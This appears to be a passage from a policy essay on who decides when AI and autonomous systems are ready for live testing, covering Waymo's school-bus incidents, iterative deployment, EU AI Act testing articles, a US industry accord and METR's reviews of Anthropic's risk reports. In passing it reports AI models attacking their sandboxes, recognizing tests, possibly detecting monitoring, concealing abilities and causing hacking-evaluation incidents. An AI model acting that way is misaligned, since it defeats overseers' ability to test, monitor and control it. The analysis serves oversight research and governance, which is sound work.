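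Waymo's record on limiting exposure is mixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. Waymo had no final fix in the spring of 2026, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

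Austin's school district counted 19 incidents involving Waymo vehicles and school buses, and asked the company to stay off the roads when children were traveling to and from school. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. The January incident happened at 7:55 in the morning, so the pause the district requested would probably have prevented it. A pause would have inconvenienced passengers for a few hours each school day, which seems acceptable when nobody yet knew how well the fix worked.

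### When the first failure is too many

Under the formula, a developer that has to see a failure before it can respond will have at least one failure. This is acceptable if the failure is driving past a bus with no child nearby, but not if it is giving someone a working design for a weapon.

Some harms also happen too fast for anyone to interrupt. The command that OpenAI's monitor missed would have caused this kind of harm if it had worked, and a faster human response would not have helped.

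For such harms, the developer needs protection that does not depend on seeing a failure first or guessing its cause. If an agent has no permission to delete anything, the developer doesn't have to foresee every reason it might delete the only copy of a database. The developer still has to show that the agent can't get around its permissions, and a model that spends an hour attacking its sandbox is a much harder test of that than one that gives up.

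A car on a public street can't avoid every irreversible harm this way, because it must be able to move among people, but it can have a second layer of protection. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. This gives some reason to think a car would have stopped for a child in the road, although 12 citations without a collision are weak evidence of it.

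Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately. This seems right, since monitoring that catches a problem within an hour may protect very well against reversible harm but not at all against irreversible harm. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### The argument over iterative deployment

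OpenAI's experience with its long-running model led it to think that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do. It therefore recommends iterative deployment, in which developers combine testing with limited, monitored use and expand access as they learn. The company says that when it improved the model's results on evaluations based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. This is the best evidence for the approach because it suggests that field experience can improve laboratory tests.

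People who want stronger evidence first reply that experience with one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, so even years of trouble-free use would have revealed little about a model that kept trying. They also argue that limited internal use may no longer be a safe way to learn. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. The staff who do the testing are worried too. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a rapidly growing gap between AI's power and people's control over it.

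After incidents in hacking evaluations in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Supporters of iterative deployment can say that the company learned from experience and corrected itself. Critics can answer that Anthropic had already used the earlier estimate to justify giving people access to powerful models, and that it corrected the estimate after incidents involving other people's computers.

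If a model can detect when it is being tested, its laboratory results are less trustworthy, which is a reason to gather evidence in the field. But it may also detect when it is being monitored, so a month without observed failures in the field could be misleading for the same reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic now accept some limit on the pace of AI development. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not think the industry had solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Delaying training goes further than limiting access, because a dangerous ability cannot appear during internal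 use of a model that has not yet been built.

Iterative deployment seems justified when the harm is repairable and each step is small. The size of a step depends on the system's abilities as well as the number of users. A model that works for days instead of minutes should start again with limited access, even if only the same ten employees use it. The developer should also write a stopping rule in advance, as researchers do in drug trials. If Waymo and Austin had agreed before the school year that the cars would stop driving during school travel hours after passing three stopped school buses, the decision in November would have required only counting the incidents.

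## Who decides that a system is ready for live testing?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school, but it could not require this, and Waymo kept operating during those hours. A precondition or a stopping rule offers limited protection if the company that wants the test can waive it. Four arrangements are common for deciding whether a system is ready for live testing.

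| Who decides | Who holds the evidence | Who can refuse | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The test goes ahead |
| A regulator that issues permits | The developer, which describes it to the regulator | The regulator | In California, no test without a permit. In much of the EU, the test may start after 30 days |
| A drug regulator and an ethics committee (US) | The developer, which submits its data and trial plan | Either of them | The regulator's silence allows the trial after 30 days, but the committee has to vote yes |
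| The developer, with an outside evaluator's advice | The developer, which chooses what to share | Only the developer | The test goes ahead, and may already have begun |

The last column matters most when reviewers are short of time. An overworked reviewer lets bad tests through if silence counts as approval, and holds up good ones if it counts as refusal.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when their staff may start using a new model on company systems. Anthropic, for example, conducts its own review before deploying a model internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the absence of such rules as necessary flexibility.

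### Ethics committees and drug regulators

An American drug company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing information and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, must also approve the plan. The committee has at least five members, including someone from outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can't vote. A hospital's managers may block a trial the committee has approved, but may not allow one it has rejected.

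The FDA's toxicologists can judge whether the first dose is too high, while the committee also asks whether volunteers will understand the risks and whether the company is recruiting them fairly. Few committees could have done the receptor calculation that would have revealed the danger of TGN1412.

The FDA can also put a phase 1 trial on hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. A drug company with too little evidence therefore has to wait, whereas a car company in the same position might argue that nobody has proved its car unsafe.

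A regulator and an ethics committee can both be wrong about a trial. The London trial in 2006 and the Rennes trial in 2016 each had approval from both. Ethics committees also differ in what they approve. In 2009, undercover investigators for the US Congress sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. A company that can choose its reviewer can therefore submit a plan to one board after another until one approves it.

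Ethics committees review medical AI when researchers test it on patients, but they rarely review road tests or hacking evaluations, where they might also be useful. A committee member with no stake in AISI's hacking tests could well have asked why the models needed internet access and who might encounter them online.

### Europe's rules for real-world testing

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a developer may test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions before selling it, if the national authority that enforces product safety rules approves the test plan. The plan sets out the test's aims, methods, places, participants, length and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow this. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six after notifying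 the authority.

Under the same article of the EU AI Act, people with suitable training and authority must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A company testing hiring software could meet the second requirement by having a recruiter reread every rejected application before filling the job. This requirement is much harder to meet for software that controls a city's water supply, because reversing a decision that flooded a street would not undo the damage.

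The EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024) requires participants' informed consent before the test. The developer must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, the right to leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people concerned, and the police must delete those people's data afterward.

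These rules protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A job applicant whose résumé the software ranks is a subject, but a bystander whose basement floods because of a test probably isn't. For bystanders, the authority's approval has to take the place of consent, much as van de Poel proposed for new technology in general. The authority can inspect a test without warning and can suspend or end it.

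Under Article 57, a developer can get closer supervision by joining a "regulatory sandbox", a program run by an authority rather than an isolated computing environment. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, which can include real-world tests, and the authority's staff give advice during the project. They can suspend testing if there is no way to reduce a serious risk. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage it causes.

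The rule that applies depends on the system. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made them law in July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes delayed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I.

| Systems | Examples | Rule for real-world tests | Main high-risk duties begin |
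|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, border control | Article 60 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, toys | Article 60, added by the 2026 amendment | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft, trains | Article 60a, where a country allows it | Set through separate laws for each industry |

The EU AI Act's testing rules have applied since August 2026. Until December 2027, the Act seems to put more conditions on testing hiring software with volunteers than on selling it, which gives a company a reason to skip the test. For cars, Article 60a leaves each country to decide whether to permit live tests and to write its own framework for them. A medical device still needs any ethics review that other laws require.

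General-purpose language models fall outside these articles unless someone builds them into a listed product or use. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. It does not require them to ask permission before a test, so a laboratory in Paris could probably have run AISI's hacking exercise without telling anyone.

Article 60 also deals more with how a developer runs the test than with whether the system is ready for it. Unlike the drug rules, it doesn't specify which laboratory results the developer must already have. An authority could ask for such results before approving the plan, but only within the 30 days.

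### The United States in late 2026

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it tests or releases an advanced language model. An executive order of June 2026 provides for early government access to such models, but developers take part voluntarily. If government testers find a dangerous ability, they can warn the company, but the order doesn't let them stop the release. A government request can still influence a release. For example, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first.

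On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The six companies that signed it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

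The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The auditors may therefore start before they have a standard to audit against.

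Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and according to Faisal, a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

None of these measures currently gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a test. An auditor who found that a supposedly sealed evaluation was online could tell the company's managers and board, who would then decide what to do. This could still help, because a board that has received a written warning can't later say it didn't know. But each company hires its own auditor, so it could choose a lenient one here too.

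### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic already has outside reviewers, and their work shows what an evaluator can achieve without a veto. In October, three METR researchers assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had supported this with a chain of claims, including that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Anthropic's report also included a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

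In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

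A conclusion that rests on a system's limited capabilities doesn't last long, because the reasoning holds only until those capabilities improve. The review covered the models of July, and Anthropic had released new ones by the time it was published.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict about the risk that AI would automate research. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and in its summary, a missing answer was counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

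METR based its October review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. For its second review of automated research, published in November, it had extensive access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

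Outsiders can't check most of that reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Even with access to the private evidence, METR couldn't settle every question, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

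### What a verifier needs to see

A verifier first needs a claim that could turn out to be false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. "Our monitoring is effective" is one example. A verifier could more easily check the claim that a named monitor stopped 297 of 300 staged escapes by a named version of a model, each within a minute.

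The verifier also has to see the original records and choose which ones to examine. METR could not have spotted the missing survey answer in a summary that counted it as a "no". The rule of three doesn't apply to 300 clean transcripts picked by the company, because the company may have left out the bad ones.

Good test results can mislead for reasons that only the developer knows. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. It is useful to ask a language model's developer whether it trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, while a carmaker might be asked whether its engineers tuned the software on the same track scenarios used in the test.

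METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors periodic reviews of a whole company over reviews of each release, and reports that deeper access let METR bound the risk with fewer caveats. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this approach and covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These reviews suit things that many models share, such as monitoring and security. They can't show that a particular version is ready for a particular test, so somebody still has to check what has changed since the last review.

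### Whether outsiders should decide

Developers have a good case for judging their own systems. They have the records, know how they trained the model and can rerun it when something looks odd. If METR had assigned six people to read the 141,006 transcripts in Anthropic's first search for incidents, at five minutes per transcript, they would have needed about 49 weeks of full-time work. Outsiders would have to rely on automated searches, perhaps using the developer's own models.

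Outsiders can also make testing more dangerous. An outside firm supplied the exercises that were online by accident, while AISI had connected its own exercises to the internet on purpose.

Developers have reasons to pass their own systems. A delay costs them sales and may let a rival get ahead. They can also make honest mistakes, because engineers who overlooked a danger while building a system are likely to overlook it again when they review it. Anthropic at first blamed its hacking incidents mainly on misconfiguration, and according to the list that Mowshowitz relays, it told Congress the same in a letter that it later walked back.

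Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the transcripts containing its fourth incident only while collecting material for METR.

It is less clear that METR can restrain Anthropic. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff, that it isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people.

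A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at Anthropic, but that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

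Gyges seems right about METR's authority, since nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to hold a model back after METR had called its evidence "far from adequate". The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to reconcile with that criticism, which an evaluator under the company's influence would be unlikely to make.

An outside reviewer's methods matter as well as its finances. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems are not ready, and developers' own reviews catch 16 of them. If an outside reviewer runs different tests and catches half of the remaining four, two go undetected. A reviewer that only reads the developers' reports will probably miss all four, even if it is honest and well paid.

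An outsider with a veto would also have to rely on judgment because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have investigators publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their conclusions. This is probably the best way to develop a standard, although Anthropic's redactions show how much a company may want to withhold.

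However, checking some preconditions doesn't require new science. An outside engineer could check in an afternoon whether an evaluation computer can reach the internet or staff can restore a deleted database. A regulator could have the power now to refuse a test if such checks fail, long before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's intentions.

For the harder questions, lawmakers could adopt a version of the FDA's power to put a trial on hold because the evidence is insufficient, so that an evaluator would not have to prove that a model is dangerous. Such a rule would sometimes delay safe systems. Under it, METR's October review might have been enough to halt the use of models that METR thought were probably low-risk. But the rule would also have given Anthropic a strong reason to produce better evidence before July.
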